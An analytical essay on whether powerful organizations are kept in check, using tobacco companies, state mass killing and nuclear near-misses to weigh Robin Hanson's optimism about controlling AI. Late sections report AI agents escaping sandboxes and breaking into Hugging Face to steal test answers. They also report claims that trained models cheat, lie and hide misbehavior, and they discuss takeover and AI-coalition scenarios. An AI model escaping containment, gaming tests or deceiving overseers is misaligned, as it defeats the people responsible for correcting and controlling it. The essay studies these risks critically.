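Lawsuits have opened the American cigarette companies' internal files, so historians know unusually well who knew what and when. The historian Robert Proctor, in *The history of the discovery of the cigarette–lung cancer link*, begins the companies' part of the story in 1946, when Lorillard's research director wrote privately that there was just enough evidence to suspect that tobacco contributed to cancer in susceptible people. In 1950 five separate studies linked smoking to lung cancer. In early 1953 a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, the maker of Camel, surveyed the research for senior management and reported that the clinical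 data were confirming the link. That summer the American Tobacco Company paid for secret animal tests to find out whether the danger came from the tobacco or the paper, and the tests showed that it came from the tobacco.

Later in 1953 three researchers published an experiment in which tar from cigarette smoke had caused tumors on the backs of mice. *Life* magazine covered it over several pages, and the companies' share prices plunged. On December 14 the heads of the largest manufacturers, except Liggett, met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to plan a response.

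*United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit, describes an agreement among cigarette companies that none would try to win customers by suggesting its cigarettes were less risky than the others'. This was a real sacrifice. That same month, one company's research director had said in a confidential interview how wonderful it would be to produce the first cancer-free cigarette, and what it would do to the competition. Without the agreement, competition might have pushed the companies to make safer products, or at least to tell the truth about each other's.

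On January 4, 1954, American tobacco companies published a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in newspapers across the country. They said that nobody had proved that smoking caused lung cancer and that more research was needed, and they kept to this position for more than forty years. They also set up a research committee. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, their public relations adviser, John W. Hill, had convinced them that supporting science was better than shunning it, because they could use research to sow doubt.

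The tobacco companies' own scientists did not share this doubt. In 1958 three visitors from British American Tobacco consulted dozens of experts in the United States, inside and outside the industry, and all but one of the experts thought the link between smoking and lung cancer was proven. In 1962 a Reynolds chemist called the evidence for it "overwhelming" and the evidence against it "scant". Yet in a 1960 poll, only a third of American doctors considered smoking a major cause of lung cancer. In 1972 the tobacco trade association made a film called *Smoking and Health: The Need to Know*, and the industry found in tests that watching it cut the share of viewers who agreed that smoking causes lung cancer from 74.9% to 57.1%.

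The companies sold low-tar brands to smokers who were worried enough to consider quitting. By the early 1970s they knew that people who switched to these brands took more puffs, inhaled more deeply or covered the ventilation holes with their fingers, and so took in about as much tar as before. The advertised tar figure was a poor proxy for the tar in a smoker's lungs, and the companies understood this better than the regulators did. They also misled the public about secondhand smoke, which harmed people who had never bought a cigarette.

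The US government sued the tobacco companies in 1999. After a nine-month trial, a judge ruled in 2006 that the companies had run a decades-long scheme to defraud smokers. She rejected one serious charge, finding that the government had not proved the companies deliberately held back safer cigarette designs. The appeals court upheld most of her decision.

Harvard Magazine (2012), in an article on Proctor's book *Golden Holocaust*, reports that tobacco killed roughly 100 million people in the twentieth century and will kill an estimated billion in the twenty-first. Proctor calculates that cigarettes cause about one death for every million smoked, after a delay of about 25 years. Manufacturers make about a penny on each cigarette, so they earn about $10,000 for each death.

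Most of those deaths can't be blamed on the agreement at the Plaza. People smoked before 1953 and went on smoking after the US Surgeon General's warning in 1964. China, where a state monopoly runs the industry, now makes close to 40% of the world's cigarettes. A fairer measure of the deception's harm is how much sooner people would have quit without it. Cigarette consumption per person in the United States began to fall after the 1964 warning. Proctor thinks millions of people would have been saved if the fall had started in 1954, though he admits nobody can give an exact number. He isn't neutral, since his book calls for abolishing cigarettes, but the companies' own files support his account of what they knew.

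### Whether the companies or their executives were to blame

The companies' lawyers raised almost exactly this question when they argued that the trial judge had found the companies guilty of a "collective intent". They said the judge had compared public statements with what the company as a whole knew, without showing that any particular person meant to deceive. RJR's petition to the Supreme Court (2010) repeated the complaint, but the Court declined to hear the case.

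The D.C. Circuit shared their doubts about collective intent. It held that a corporation acts and wills only through its employees, so a particular employee must have had the wrongful intent. But it thought the judge had good grounds to infer that senior executives did. In 1971 the president of Philip Morris said on television that smoking did not endanger pregnant women or their babies, two years after his head of research had told him otherwise. William Farone, a scientist who worked at the company for eighteen years, testified that its executives never disputed the evidence with him and instead talked about how the company should respond to it.

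The law blamed people, but those people changed over time. The executives who met in 1953 had gone by the 1990s, and their successors were still calling the question open. The court accepted that the scheme had carried on as a unit despite changes of personnel. If a few bad men had caused the harm, it should have faded when they retired. It seems more likely that anyone who took the job inherited a business that depended on denying the evidence, along with legal advice about what an admission would cost.

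Liggett's history shows that tobacco executives had some choice. The company had eventually joined the other tobacco companies, but in the 1990s it admitted that smoking is addictive and causes cancer, and it helped the government against its rivals. It was small and sold mainly discount cigarettes, so it had less to lose. Philip Morris's executives could certainly have tried to do the same, but this one case doesn't establish that their company could have done so and prospered.

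*The science of spin* lists other organizations that have used similar methods: asbestos companies, makers of the insecticide DDT, opioid manufacturers and the National Football League, which obscured the link between football and brain damage. These organizations had little in common except that their income depended on something harmful. The list includes only organizations that hid the truth, so it doesn't show how many others discovered a danger and admitted it.

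### Deaths caused by states

The political scientist Rudolph Rummel spent much of his career counting the people whom governments had killed. He coined the word **democide** for this, and meant by it the intentional killing of unarmed people by officials acting on government policy or orders. He included deaths in labor camps and some famines, but not soldiers killed in battle. His web page *20th Century Democide* shows how he reached his final total for 1900 to 1999:

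| | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Original total | 174 million |
| Added for China's famine of 1958–1962 | 38 million |
| Added for colonial rule | 50 million |
| Final total | 262 million |

By his count, this was six times the number killed in combat in all the century's wars.

Other scholars have questioned the figures. Barbara Harff, who studies genocide, wrote in a 1996 review that Rummel almost always chose numbers close to the highest guesses. His totals also depend heavily on his broad definition of "killed". He attributed almost 21 million deaths to Nazi Germany, while Harff counts about 5.5 million people whom the Nazis killed because of their ethnic, religious or national group. Most of the difference is real victims, such as Soviet prisoners of war who were starved. Harff herself first used estimates of 1.9 to 3 million deaths for Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge, then lowered them after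 reading a demographic study that suggested 1.2 to 1.3 million.

Dulić (2004), in *Tito's Slaughterhouse*, checked Rummel's count of over a million victims in communist Yugoslavia. He found that many of the sources were hearsay or claims by highly biased writers, and that population research pointed to a much lower number. He also criticized Rummel's method of taking a middle value between high and low estimates, which assumes that errors in both directions cancel out. They often don't, because estimates can't fall below zero but can be too high by any amount. If the true number is 100,000 and the estimates run from 50,000 to a million, the midpoint is 525,000.

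Harff has since become more sympathetic. She points out that killers rarely keep honest records and that anyone comparing 190 countries has to accept imprecision. The uncertainty is enormous, but even if governments killed only a third as many people as in Rummel's original total, they killed 58 million.

Rummel explained mass killing by saying that power kills, and absolute power kills absolutely. Harff thinks power only makes mass killing possible. Saudi Arabia is among the most authoritarian states, but its executions number in the hundreds. Sri Lanka was a democracy when its forces killed between 13,000 and 30,000 people while putting down a rebellion in 1989 and 1990. Harff found that the largest death tolls came from governments trying to remake society to fit an ideology.

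Leaders made much of the difference to how many people the Soviet state killed, even though its ideology might look like a goal that belonged to the state itself. The Soviet secret police recorded shooting about 680,000 people in 1937 and 1938, in a campaign that Stalin started and ended. After he died in 1953, the Soviet Union kept its party, its official ideology and a powerful secret police, but it never again killed on anything like that scale. In the tobacco case, by contrast, the conduct continued after the people changed.

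China's famine is harder to classify. Rummel at first left it out of his count, then added 38 million deaths when he decided that the government had intended them. Many historians give lower figures, and much of the disaster came from using reported harvests as a proxy for real ones. Local officials were under pressure to report record harvests to their superiors, and the state took grain according to those reports. If a district grew 100 tons, reported 200, and had to hand over 30% of what it had reported, it gave up 60 tons and kept 40. An honest report would have left it with 70. This could happen without anyone wanting people to starve. But in 1959 the defense minister, Peng Dehuai, told Mao Zedong that the policy was failing, and Mao dismissed him and continued it. At least from then on, Mao's wishes explain a good deal of the famine.

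Stalin and Mao had recognizably human motives, so they don't fit Benthall's picture of an inhuman mind with inhuman motives. The state gave them millions of people to carry out their orders. Their human motives don't make states any less dangerous, but they do suggest that who runs a state matters more than Benthall's picture implies.

### Benefits, and threats to human survival

Organizations also do a great deal of good. Smallpox killed perhaps 300 million people in the twentieth century, more than Rummel's final total for governments. The World Health Organization and national health services wiped it out with a vaccination campaign that ended in 1977. No individual could have done that. The Soviet Union had proposed the campaign in 1958, only twenty years after Stalin's mass shootings, and it donated more than a billion doses of vaccine. In 1900 more than a third of the world's children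 died before the age of five, and today about 4% do. Organizations deserve much of the credit, since they built the sewers, ran the clinics and made the drugs.

These benefits count against the idea that organizations' goals are generally hostile to ours, though they don't cancel the harms. Health services and drug companies mostly get what they want by giving people what those people want. Tobacco companies did this too, to some extent, but then protected their sales when it turned out that their product was killing customers.

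None of these harms came close to ending humanity. In the century that Rummel studied, the world's population rose from about 1.6 billion to 6 billion. Cigarette companies need living customers, and even the most murderous governments wanted subjects to rule. Deaths in the hundreds of millions are reason enough to worry about organizations, but it doesn't follow that a powerful agent with bad goals could do nothing worse.

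States own about 12,000 nuclear warheads, down from a peak of about 70,000 in the 1980s. Rummel compared his total to the death toll of a major nuclear war spread over a century, but such a war might kill far more people. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that more than five billion people could starve after a full-scale war between the United States and Russia, because smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. That is about nineteen times Rummel's final total. Other researchers expect much less smoke to reach the upper atmosphere.

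No government wants a nuclear war, but one could happen anyway. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder climbing the fence and set off the sabotage alarm. The intruder was a bear, according to Scott Sagan, a political scientist who has studied such incidents. At another base, in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm wrongly, and it sounded the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer had to drive onto the runway, flashing his lights, to stop them.

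In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided that it was a false alarm and told his superiors so. He was right, and sunlight on clouds had apparently triggered the satellites' sensors. A more obedient officer might have passed on the warning.

Nobody wanted a war in either incident. The danger came from machinery and procedures that large organizations had built to act quickly, so neither incident fits the choice between an organization's goals and its leaders' wishes. Leaders' wishes also matter, since an American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent. Nuclear arsenals therefore show that organizations can put most of humanity at risk while pursuing a goal as ordinary as defense. It is less clear whether they could cause human extinction. Even after the war that Xia's team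 modeled, billions of people would probably survive, and the states that fought it would have no reason to kill them.

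## Hanson's argument that powerful organizations are kept in check

Robin Hanson accepts that organizations fight wars, steal and lie, but he thinks we control them well enough anyway and that this is a reason to be calmer about AI. He made the argument most fully on his blog in 2017, when people were proposing many ways to control future AI, including adding kill switches, requiring systems to ask permission before acting, and designing their motives so that they would want to help us. Hanson pointed out that we do little of this with organizations.

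### The argument

His reasoning has four steps:

1. Most firms, cities and nations are more powerful than most individuals, and also smarter.
2. The people who create an organization have good reasons to keep control of it. If they lose control, they may lose their investment, and the rest of the world may sue them or retaliate.
3. Outsiders therefore don't need to pay much attention to how an organization manages itself.
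4. The same should be true of advanced AI, unless there is a foom.

Hanson argued that outsiders can still defend themselves through law, competition, social norms and politics. If a chemical company poisons a river, prosecutors can charge the company and its managers, and customers can buy from someone else. People the company never hurt may snub its executives, and will earn their own friends' respect by doing so. Politicians can shut the company out of their coalitions and pass laws that hurt it. None of these responses requires anyone to approve the company's actions in advance or find out what its directors really want.

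As evidence that these methods work, Hanson noted that no organization has destroyed the world. Small organizations usually survive beside large ones that could try to absorb them by force. Outsiders can also influence organizations and gain from them, for example by voting in elections or buying shares.

Hanson claimed only that organizations remain largely under control in most important ways. He granted that the usual methods of control sometimes fail, and that each generation slowly loses control of the world to the next. He also advised anyone who builds advanced AI into an organization to consider the risk of losing control of it. But he doubted that everyone else should worry decades or centuries ahead, before anyone knew what the systems would look like.

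Hanson (2022), in *Foom Update*, added that the way to control something usually depends on its details, so people have normally waited until they had examples to study. He argued that nobody in the year 1000 could have thought usefully about how to control cars or international courts. In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he argued against building up a field of AI safety research early by comparing it to founding a field in the year 1000 to study nuclear war. He said that the time to build a field is just before you need it.

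These checks would fail in a foom, in which one small project becomes more powerful than everyone else put together within months. Nobody could then punish it or compete with it, so our safety would depend on how its builders had designed it at the start. Hanson therefore thought that most of the case for working on AI risk early depended on how likely a foom is.

### The case against a foom

Hanson's stories about UberTool and the super-city made a foom sound implausible. He also has evidence about how innovation normally happens.

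Because a foom is local, one project that starts tiny has to improve far faster than all the others combined. Suppose it begins with a thousandth of the world's ability to innovate. To match the rest of the world, its ability must double about ten times relative to everyone else's. If it has six months, its ability must double every 18 days, even if nobody else improves.

When Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, Hanson asked what could give one project such an advantage. He thinks being smarter takes thousands of better parts. Better software may well make it easier to write better software, but this helps everyone who has software. A project that sells its improvements helps its rivals, and one that hides them gives up the income it needs to grow. Hanson compared people who expect a foom to someone in the year 1000 who hears that something called industry is coming and pictures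 a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the town square.

One reader replied that a new idea can reorganize things that already exist, without anyone having to build thousands of better parts. Ships, trucks and ports already existed when Malcolm McLean started moving goods in standard metal boxes, and world trade was reorganized around the boxes. This was a big innovation but not a foom, because the change took decades after McLean's first container ship sailed in 1956, and other shipping lines copied him.

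In the AI Impacts interview, Hanson discussed how "lumpy" innovation is, meaning how much of it comes in a few large jumps. He measured research ideas by their citations. The most cited papers receive only a fairly small share of all citations, and the pattern is about the same in every academic field. The speed and efficiency of the best locomotives have also risen fairly smoothly since about 1800. He accepted that AlphaGo was a jump, but thought it was no larger than other jumps in the previous 70 years of computing.

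Lumpiness affects when we should start to prepare. Suppose that human-level AI is 200 years away on average. If it depends on a single breakthrough that is equally likely in any year, there is a 0.5% chance of it next year, which Hanson agreed would be high enough to justify doing something now. If it instead depends on many small advances, such as 200 independent steps that average a year each, it will very probably take between 170 and 230 years, and there is practically no chance that it will take under ten.

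We can't tell from the calculation how many steps are left. If there were only three, AI would almost certainly arrive within ten years, however smooth progress had been. Hanson thought in 2019 that human-level AI was at least a century away, partly because experienced researchers had said it wasn't close. Progress since then has made a century look far too long. His evidence about lumpiness still helps us judge whether one project will get far ahead of all the others. But even for this, citations are only a rough guide, because they measure how much attention a paper gets rather than how much it improves a machine.

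*Foom Update* made three observations about the AI systems of 2022:

- Their values were simple and separate from the rest of the system.
- They did almost nothing to improve themselves.
- The best system was not much better than the second or third best.

Hanson called this weak evidence because he thought advanced AI was still a long way off. The observation about self-improvement is out of date, now that AI companies use their models to build the next ones. The observation about rivals has held up better, since AI has begun to speed up its own development without producing the kind of lead a foom needs.

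### A decade of warning

Hanson returned to the subject in a 2023 post, *AI Risk, Again*. The world economy now doubles about every fifteen years, and he expects AI eventually to make it double every few months or faster. Extrapolating from earlier changes of this kind, he estimated that the transition would last roughly a decade, which seemed to him long enough for ordinary testing of computer systems to reveal any problems with their goals.

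In *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (2023), Liron Shapira, who expects AI to be very dangerous, quoted much of the post and objected to this way of reasoning. Shapira asked readers to imagine an enormous nuclear bomb falling on New York. To predict whether it would kill everybody on Earth, we would study blasts and fallout. Knowing that economic transitions have usually taken longer than a few minutes wouldn't help. Shapira asked when Hanson's kind of extrapolation applies.

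Hanson answered that Shapira had no other basis for estimating how fast things would happen and was only appealing to uncertainty. He also thought the disaster scenario needed several further assumptions that were unlikely from the start. This is a reasonable reply to somebody who claims to know that a foom will happen, but it defends the ten-year figure less well because, as one reader of Hanson's post pointed out, Hanson was predicting the next transition from only three earlier ones.

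Another reader disagreed with Hanson's claim that large parts of the world took off together in each of those three transitions. The reader answered that the first began with a few thousand early humans in East Africa, the second with between 100,000 and a million farmers in Mesopotamia, and the third with a few million people in Britain. Each group, or at least its way of life, then took over most of the world. Other human species are extinct apart from some of their genes, and few hunter-gatherers remain.

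These cases don't support a foom, since the first two took thousands of years and other countries began to copy British industry within decades. But they count against the idea that slow change is safe, because farmers gradually pushed hunter-gatherers off most of the good land.

### Coordination inside a dominant AI

In the 2023 post, Hanson also listed other things an AI would need to take over by itself. It would have to stop other projects from using its key innovation. It would need its own plans and goals, rather than being a tool. Its testers would have to miss that its behavior was going to change. Once it had grown, it would have to manage what he called its "now-enormous internal coordination problems".

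He was thinking of what happens as organizations grow. Suppose an AI runs as a million copies, and some design chips while others trade shares or break into computers. There are about 500 billion pairs of copies. Each copy can pay attention to only a few others, so two may both solve the same problem or spoil each other's plans. A large company has these problems with far fewer staff.

Shapira thought that a superintelligence would be powerful enough to overcome this. A reader of Hanson's post gave a more specific answer. Engineers train a neural network by **gradient descent**, which repeatedly makes small changes to all of the network's internal connections, each in the direction that improves the network's score. All the parts therefore develop to serve one measure. The reader wrote that Microsoft would be much more powerful if its chief executive could link the share price directly to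 changes in every employee's brain.

This answers part of Hanson's point. Coordination is difficult partly because people want different things, and training could greatly reduce that problem among the parts of a network, or among copies of it. It is also difficult because people know different things, and copies that have spent a month on separate tasks will know different things too. They can exchange what they have learned much faster than people can talk, but something still has to decide which of it matters. So Hanson has identified a real difficulty that would slow a growing AI down, but he hasn't shown that it would stop one. The AI only needs to coordinate better than the people and companies that oppose it.

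### Law in place of shared values

Much of the work on AI risk aims to give machines the right values. In 2009 Hanson argued that good law matters more, and that both his students and the experts at a workshop were missing this point. He had asked the students what sort of future robots they wanted, and most said short, stupid and easy to kill. The experts, who met that same week, were happy to have impressive robots but mostly agreed that giving them the right values was very important.

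Hanson asked readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. We would want a place where we could earn a living, buy good things cheaply and feel safe from robbery and murder. Few of us would look for a nation of short and sickly people, or pick one by its answers to a survey about values. He thought we should judge immigrants in a similar way, by whether they are productive and obey the law.

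Hanson argued that as long as robots are not vastly more capable than we are, we should want them as partners who settle disputes by a law that both sides accept. If robots can get what they want only through trade, it doesn't matter much what they want. On this view, a robot that cares only about paperclips is harmless if it has to buy the steel to make them.

Later, when robots are far more capable, we would be like people choosing where to retire. With few skills to sell, we would live on our savings and need the robots to respect our property. Hanson's main hope was that robots would use the same law among themselves as they use with us. Any robot that wanted to keep its own property safe would then have a reason to uphold the law that protected ours. In such a rich world, even a modest income could keep humans comfortable.

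Hanson did allow that robots with the vote might overturn the law and that very unhappy ones might revolt. One reader thought he had underestimated the danger of concentrated power. The reader argued that for most of history, people with swords took what they liked, and fair markets appeared only where something stopped the strongest from cheating. The reader concluded that the law would need a way to prevent any robot from gaining too much power.

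Some powerful societies have also protected their own members' property while taking property from others. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that the state of Georgia had no authority over the lands of the Cherokee, a Native American nation that had treaties with the United States. Six years later American soldiers drove most of the Cherokee off those lands anyway, and thousands died. White Americans' titles to their own farms remained just as secure. So even if robots needed property law among themselves, they might be able to exclude us from its protection.

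### Whether owners' incentives are enough

Hanson's argument assumes that a company will look after its own AI because the company suffers if it loses control. A participant in the discussion of his 2017 post argued that this differs from overfishing, because whoever deploys a system and loses control of it loses value directly, while someone who overfishes bears only a little of the harm.

The company bears some of the cost, but perhaps not much of it. Suppose a company worth $50 billion is about to release an AI that has a 1% chance of doing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage to the world is $100 billion. But the company can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is at most $500 million. If it expects to earn $1 billion from the release, it will go ahead. If the AI killed everyone, no one could sue the company.

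Hanson later proposed special liability rules for AI that quickly becomes powerful, partly in response to calls for a pause in AI development. One blogger first thought such rules would amount to a near-total ban, but then decided they were a modest improvement on a pause. He suggested requiring the most ambitious laboratories to carry insurance for roughly $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. An insurer would want to inspect a laboratory before taking on that much risk.

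Governments already inspect some organizations or require approval before they act. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at nuclear power plants, bank supervisors examine banks' loans, and drug companies need permission to sell a new medicine. In all these fields, a badly run organization can do great harm to outsiders. Hanson wrote that we mostly control organizations without approving their actions in advance, which is true of restaurants and furniture makers. But if advanced AI is more like a nuclear plant, our usual practice would be to inspect it closely.

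Hanson thinks this kind of regulation has often done more harm than good. In *AI Risk, Again* he wrote that rules inspired by nightmare scenarios had kept nuclear power from reaching most of its potential for seventy years, and that vague fears had mostly stopped other promising technologies too. This is a serious loss and an argument against a particular way of controlling organizations, but it doesn't show that their owners' incentives would have been enough.

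A company also has to notice that it is losing control. Shapira had written as though the owners would be facing a superintelligence. Hanson objected that the AI would be superintelligent only after the foom, so its intelligence couldn't explain why the owners had failed to notice it growing. Someone else answered that the owners could miss it even without a superintelligence, because companies had no good way to measure the qualities that make a model dangerous and nothing that would automatically stop the training when a model acquired them. Even if they had both, managers might see the warning, find that the model seemed fine in tests, and carry on.

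Another participant said that nearly every business tracks its revenue in detail and would soon investigate if its customers became unhappy. The critic replied that such investigations would find only some faults in ordinary software, and that an AI preparing to take over would have no reason to upset customers beforehand.

In July 2026 OpenAI did lose control of some of its own AI agents. According to thezvi's newsletter *AI #178* (2026), models that the company was using internally had repeatedly broken out of their sandboxes, the closed computer environments meant to contain them. In one case a swarm of agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. OpenAI had strong reasons to prevent this but failed. The break-in involved no foom or superintelligence, and it harmed a different company.

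The incident also fits Hanson's picture in some ways, since the agents didn't take over the world and OpenAI could respond by building stronger sandboxes and supervising its models better. thezvi thinks these measures don't fix the underlying problem, which is that the way companies train the models makes them misaligned. He also thinks companies catch the serious incidents only because the models don't yet try very hard to hide what they are doing.

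### Who is strong enough to retaliate

Courts, regulators and rival companies can keep a large oil company in check, but an ordinary customer can't. Those courts, regulators and rivals are large organizations too, so Hanson's examples mostly show organizations restraining others of similar strength, which doesn't show that weak agents can control much stronger ones.

States can be very hard for their own citizens to control. In North Korea, the government writes the laws and appoints the judges. Citizens can't switch to another government, because they aren't allowed to leave. Anyone who organizes against the government goes to prison, and anyone who shuns an official risks their life. None of Hanson's four methods works from inside the country, and governments that their citizens couldn't control have killed enormous numbers of people.

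Outsiders haven't had much success restraining North Korea either. The country has about 0.3% of the world's people and a much smaller share of its wealth. Yet it has tested nuclear weapons since 2006, despite years of sanctions, and nobody has removed its government, partly because a war could kill huge numbers of people in South Korea. This is a problem for Hanson's treatment of a foom as the main exception. An agent can escape control without being stronger than the rest of the world combined if punishing it would do more harm than others will accept.

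The British East India Company shows how a firm can escape control. In 1765 it gained the right to collect taxes in Bengal. A famine began there a few years later, and the company kept collecting taxes while a large part of the population starved. The people of Bengal had no vote in the company and no court that could stop it. Restraint came only after the famine, from the British state, a stronger organization that the company depended on for its charter. Parliament began to supervise the company in 1773, and the government took over its Indian territories in 1858.

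Hanson's claim that small organizations can survive beside large ones has better support. The United Nations had 51 members when it was founded in 1945 and has 193 today, mostly because colonies became independent. Luxembourg is richer per person than any of its neighbors, none of which has tried to annex it since the Second World War. But those colonies existed because empires had earlier absorbed most of Africa and much of Asia. Small states are safe when strong ones think conquest is wrong or not worth the trouble, and strong states haven't always thought so.

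Our survival so far is also weaker evidence than it seems. Organizations have had the weapons to kill a large part of humanity for only about 70 years. If they had a 1% chance of starting such a catastrophe each year, we would have about an even chance of getting through 70 years without one. So our survival doesn't rule out a risk that most people would find alarming, even from today's organizations.

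Hanson's argument applies less well to agents more capable than any organization. Shapira granted that large organizations are somewhat superintelligent, but expected AI to go much further. Organizations are also much worse at strategy than at engineering, which may be one reason we can usually see what they are doing in time to stop them. An AI far better than people at strategy and deception would be hard to control in ways that a company like Boeing is not.

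### AIs that act together

In 2017 Hanson gave only two main reasons for society to worry about AI: a foom, or a wish for the present generation to control all future ones. Soon afterward he ran a Twitter poll that offered a third, that property rights might fail. Property rights could fail without a foom if many AI systems, none of them dominant, found they could do better by ignoring human law together.

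Yudkowsky has argued that twenty superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with each other but not with humanity, because they could make agreements by examining each other's code, and humans couldn't reason reliably about that code. Hanson found it quite implausible that AIs would all join forces to get around competition.

A critic on LessWrong answered that European powers fought each other constantly but still divided up most of Africa among themselves. The critic imagined a Native American prophet who had absorbed Hanson's ideas and assured his people, disastrously wrongly, that whatever laws kept the peace among Europeans would protect them too. Humans have also taken over the land of horses and other animals without uniting under one ruler.

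Hanson replied that he could believe AIs would become powerful, but not that they would naturally form a coalition against us. Horses didn't build humans or bring them into a horse society where each human began by serving a particular horse. He thinks an AI that works for a bank has more in common with that bank than with a rival bank's AI.

The critic then invented a case in which the newcomers do begin as servants. The island of Atlantis hires European craftsmen and buys European slaves. Its religion forbids Atlanteans to learn how European technology works, just as humans may one day be unable to follow what AIs are doing. By 1800 Europeans outnumber the natives by a hundred to one and run nearly the whole economy, including its research. Although the Europeans arrived gradually and on terms the Atlanteans chose, the critic thought the Atlanteans should have been frightened from the start.

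The Atlantis story shows that a gradual and peaceful beginning doesn't guarantee a safe end. It is less useful for judging how likely a coalition is, because the Europeans already share a background that sets them apart from the natives. AIs in competing firms might have less in common than the Europeans do, but they might also have far more, since thousands of firms can use copies of the same model. The bank's AI and its rival's may differ only in their instructions. Hanson doesn't address this possibility in his reply, although the critic had raised it.

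*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) gives a more recent version of the worry. It presents three lectures by Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback, with an introduction by the podcast host Rob Wiblin. Christiano expects there could soon be billions of AI agents that are better than the best humans at almost everything. He argues that present training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. He thinks the chance of a takeover would be about 50% if we built AI as fast and as easily as we could.

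This change would be very fast, but it wouldn't require one small project to overtake the world, so Hanson's evidence against a foom is only a weak objection to it. His doubts about coalitions are a stronger one. Christiano regards the break-in at Hugging Face as a partial rehearsal, since the agents took over the computers running their own test. But he says they had no ambition to seize power in general and didn't treat humans as obstacles to overcome. The incident is evidence that AI agents can break the law together when they share a task, but it doesn't show that agents with different tasks and owners would do so.

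### Hanson's position in 2026

In his most recent statement on the subject, *Beware Othering AIs* (September 25, 2026), Hanson compares the fear of AI to the way people have always treated outsiders, as clever barbarians who would kill us if we didn't kill or enslave them first. He thinks culture is what lets humans live together, and that we are giving ours to AIs as we build them. In his view, AIs may need discipline now, while they are young, but eventually they can be free.

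Hanson's conclusion has hardly changed: he still thinks we can live with very capable AI without controlling it completely. His diagnosis isn't new either, since he had written a few years earlier that the best single explanation for people's disagreement about AI was how much they "other" it. But his reason for trusting AIs has changed. In 2009 he thought we needn't care much about robots' values if they obeyed the law, and in 2017 he relied on law, competition, norms and politics. Now he relies mainly on AIs having learned from us to be civilized. These positions are compatible, since respect for the law is part of a culture, but the new one depends much more on what goes on inside the AI. Training that teaches models to cheat for high scores would therefore directly threaten it.

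His advice to wait has also become harder to apply. He said people should work on controlling a technology once they had concrete examples of it, and by 2026 they had AI agents that broke out of their sandboxes. By his standard, it is now reasonable to work on controlling them, whatever the chance of a foom. His remark about discipline suggests he might partly agree, though he doesn't say in the post what the discipline should be.

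Hanson no longer writes mainly about AI. His archive lists twelve posts between September 18 and October 26, 2026, and only one has AI in its title. Many of the others are about what he calls cultural drift, his worry that modern societies keep changing their values and customs without finding out whether the changes help them survive. If he is right, human culture is a less dependable thing to pass on to machines than he assumes in his post about AI.

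## Hanson on descendants and emulated minds

Hanson has another argument for staying calm about AI that doesn't depend on how we control firms or states. He holds that powerful machines with unfamiliar values would be our descendants, and that people have always had to live with descendants who grew stronger than them and wanted different things. He made it in two short replies in 2012. One was to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had argued that machines will far surpass us within centuries unless something stops them. The other was to Muehlhauser and Salamon's paper on the intelligence explosion.

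### Growth and the gap between generations

Hanson's 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion* starts from three long trends:

1. Humanity's total power has kept growing.
2. The growth has sped up, mostly in a few big jumps.
3. Our values have changed too, and faster when our power grew faster. Genes carried many of the early changes, and culture carries most of them today.

People live at least as long as their ancestors did and see more change in a lifetime. They share the world for decades with younger people who are more capable and whose values they may dislike. AI could make this gap much wider, but Hanson thinks the problem is old. To show this, he quoted a passage in which Muehlhauser and Salamon warned about machines that would outdo us at science, persuasion and strategy and would have no need to bargain with us. He replaced "machines" and "AI" with "descendants" and argued that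 the worry remained. He thinks it hardly matters whether our descendants are biological or machines.

Hanson's reply to Chalmers gives figures for the speed of economic growth. For foragers and farmers, he measured growth by population, since most people then lived near subsistence and the economy grew about as fast as the population did.

| Era | Time to double | Compared with the era before |
|---|---|---|
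| Foragers | about 100,000 years | |
| Farmers | about 1,000 years | 100 times as fast |
| Industry | about 15 years | 67 times as fast |

The first figure assumes that the number of foragers grew from ten thousand to ten million, about ten doublings, over roughly a million years. Hanson later preferred a quarter of a million years per doubling. If a new era sped up growth as much as farming or industry did, the economy would double every two or three months, or every three weeks using his later figure for foragers. He expects such an era to begin within a century or so, because the industrial era has already had about as many doublings as the earlier eras. He admits these predictions sound fantastic and rest on very few cases.

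Chalmers wrote about machines as far beyond the smartest human as humans are beyond mice. Hanson answered that what matters is how much a whole civilization can do. He thought that at many mental tasks, our civilization is already as far beyond our ancestors of 100,000 years ago as they were beyond a mouse, so we only need to continue the trend. Like Benthall, he counted what people achieve together with their tools.

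In *The Singularity*, a reply to 26 commentaries on his work, Chalmers thought average IQ scores were rising too slowly to produce a gap like the one between a mouse and a human. They have been rising by about three points a decade, which would add only 90 points over three centuries. He saw more potential in economic and cultural growth, but said Hanson had given no argument for the enormous speed-up this would require. Hanson did have an argument, based on the pattern of past jumps in growth, though two jumps are weak evidence for a third.

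### Contracts with the future

Hanson distinguished two kinds of conflict between generations, one over resources and the other over behavior. As people grow old, they become weaker than the young, who could neglect or even kill them. In rich countries, strangers mostly keep their promises to retirees, although fraud, taxes and inflation reduce their savings. Parents also want their descendants to keep their religion, customs and loyalties, but over several generations they usually fail to achieve this.

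His remedy for both is to enforce contracts. People would save while they are strong, in return for support when they are weak. They could also leave money to their descendants on condition that they keep up something the givers cared about. Interest would greatly increase what they could offer, since $1,000 growing at 3% a year above inflation becomes about $370,000 in two centuries. Courts now enforce few such conditions, because people dislike the dead controlling the living. Hanson wants courts to enforce them so consistently that breaking them becomes unthinkable. Descendants who broke our contracts would then weaken their own, as with robots and property law.

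He thought this far easier and safer than the ideal Chalmers had described, in which designers prove that an AI, and every AI it goes on to build, will always have benign values. Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted something similar, and wanted the world to slow down until somebody knew how to do it. Hanson called people with this aim "value totalitarians". In his account, they would control institutions in detail and give up economic growth to prevent unwanted changes in values, as political totalitarians do to prevent unwanted political change.

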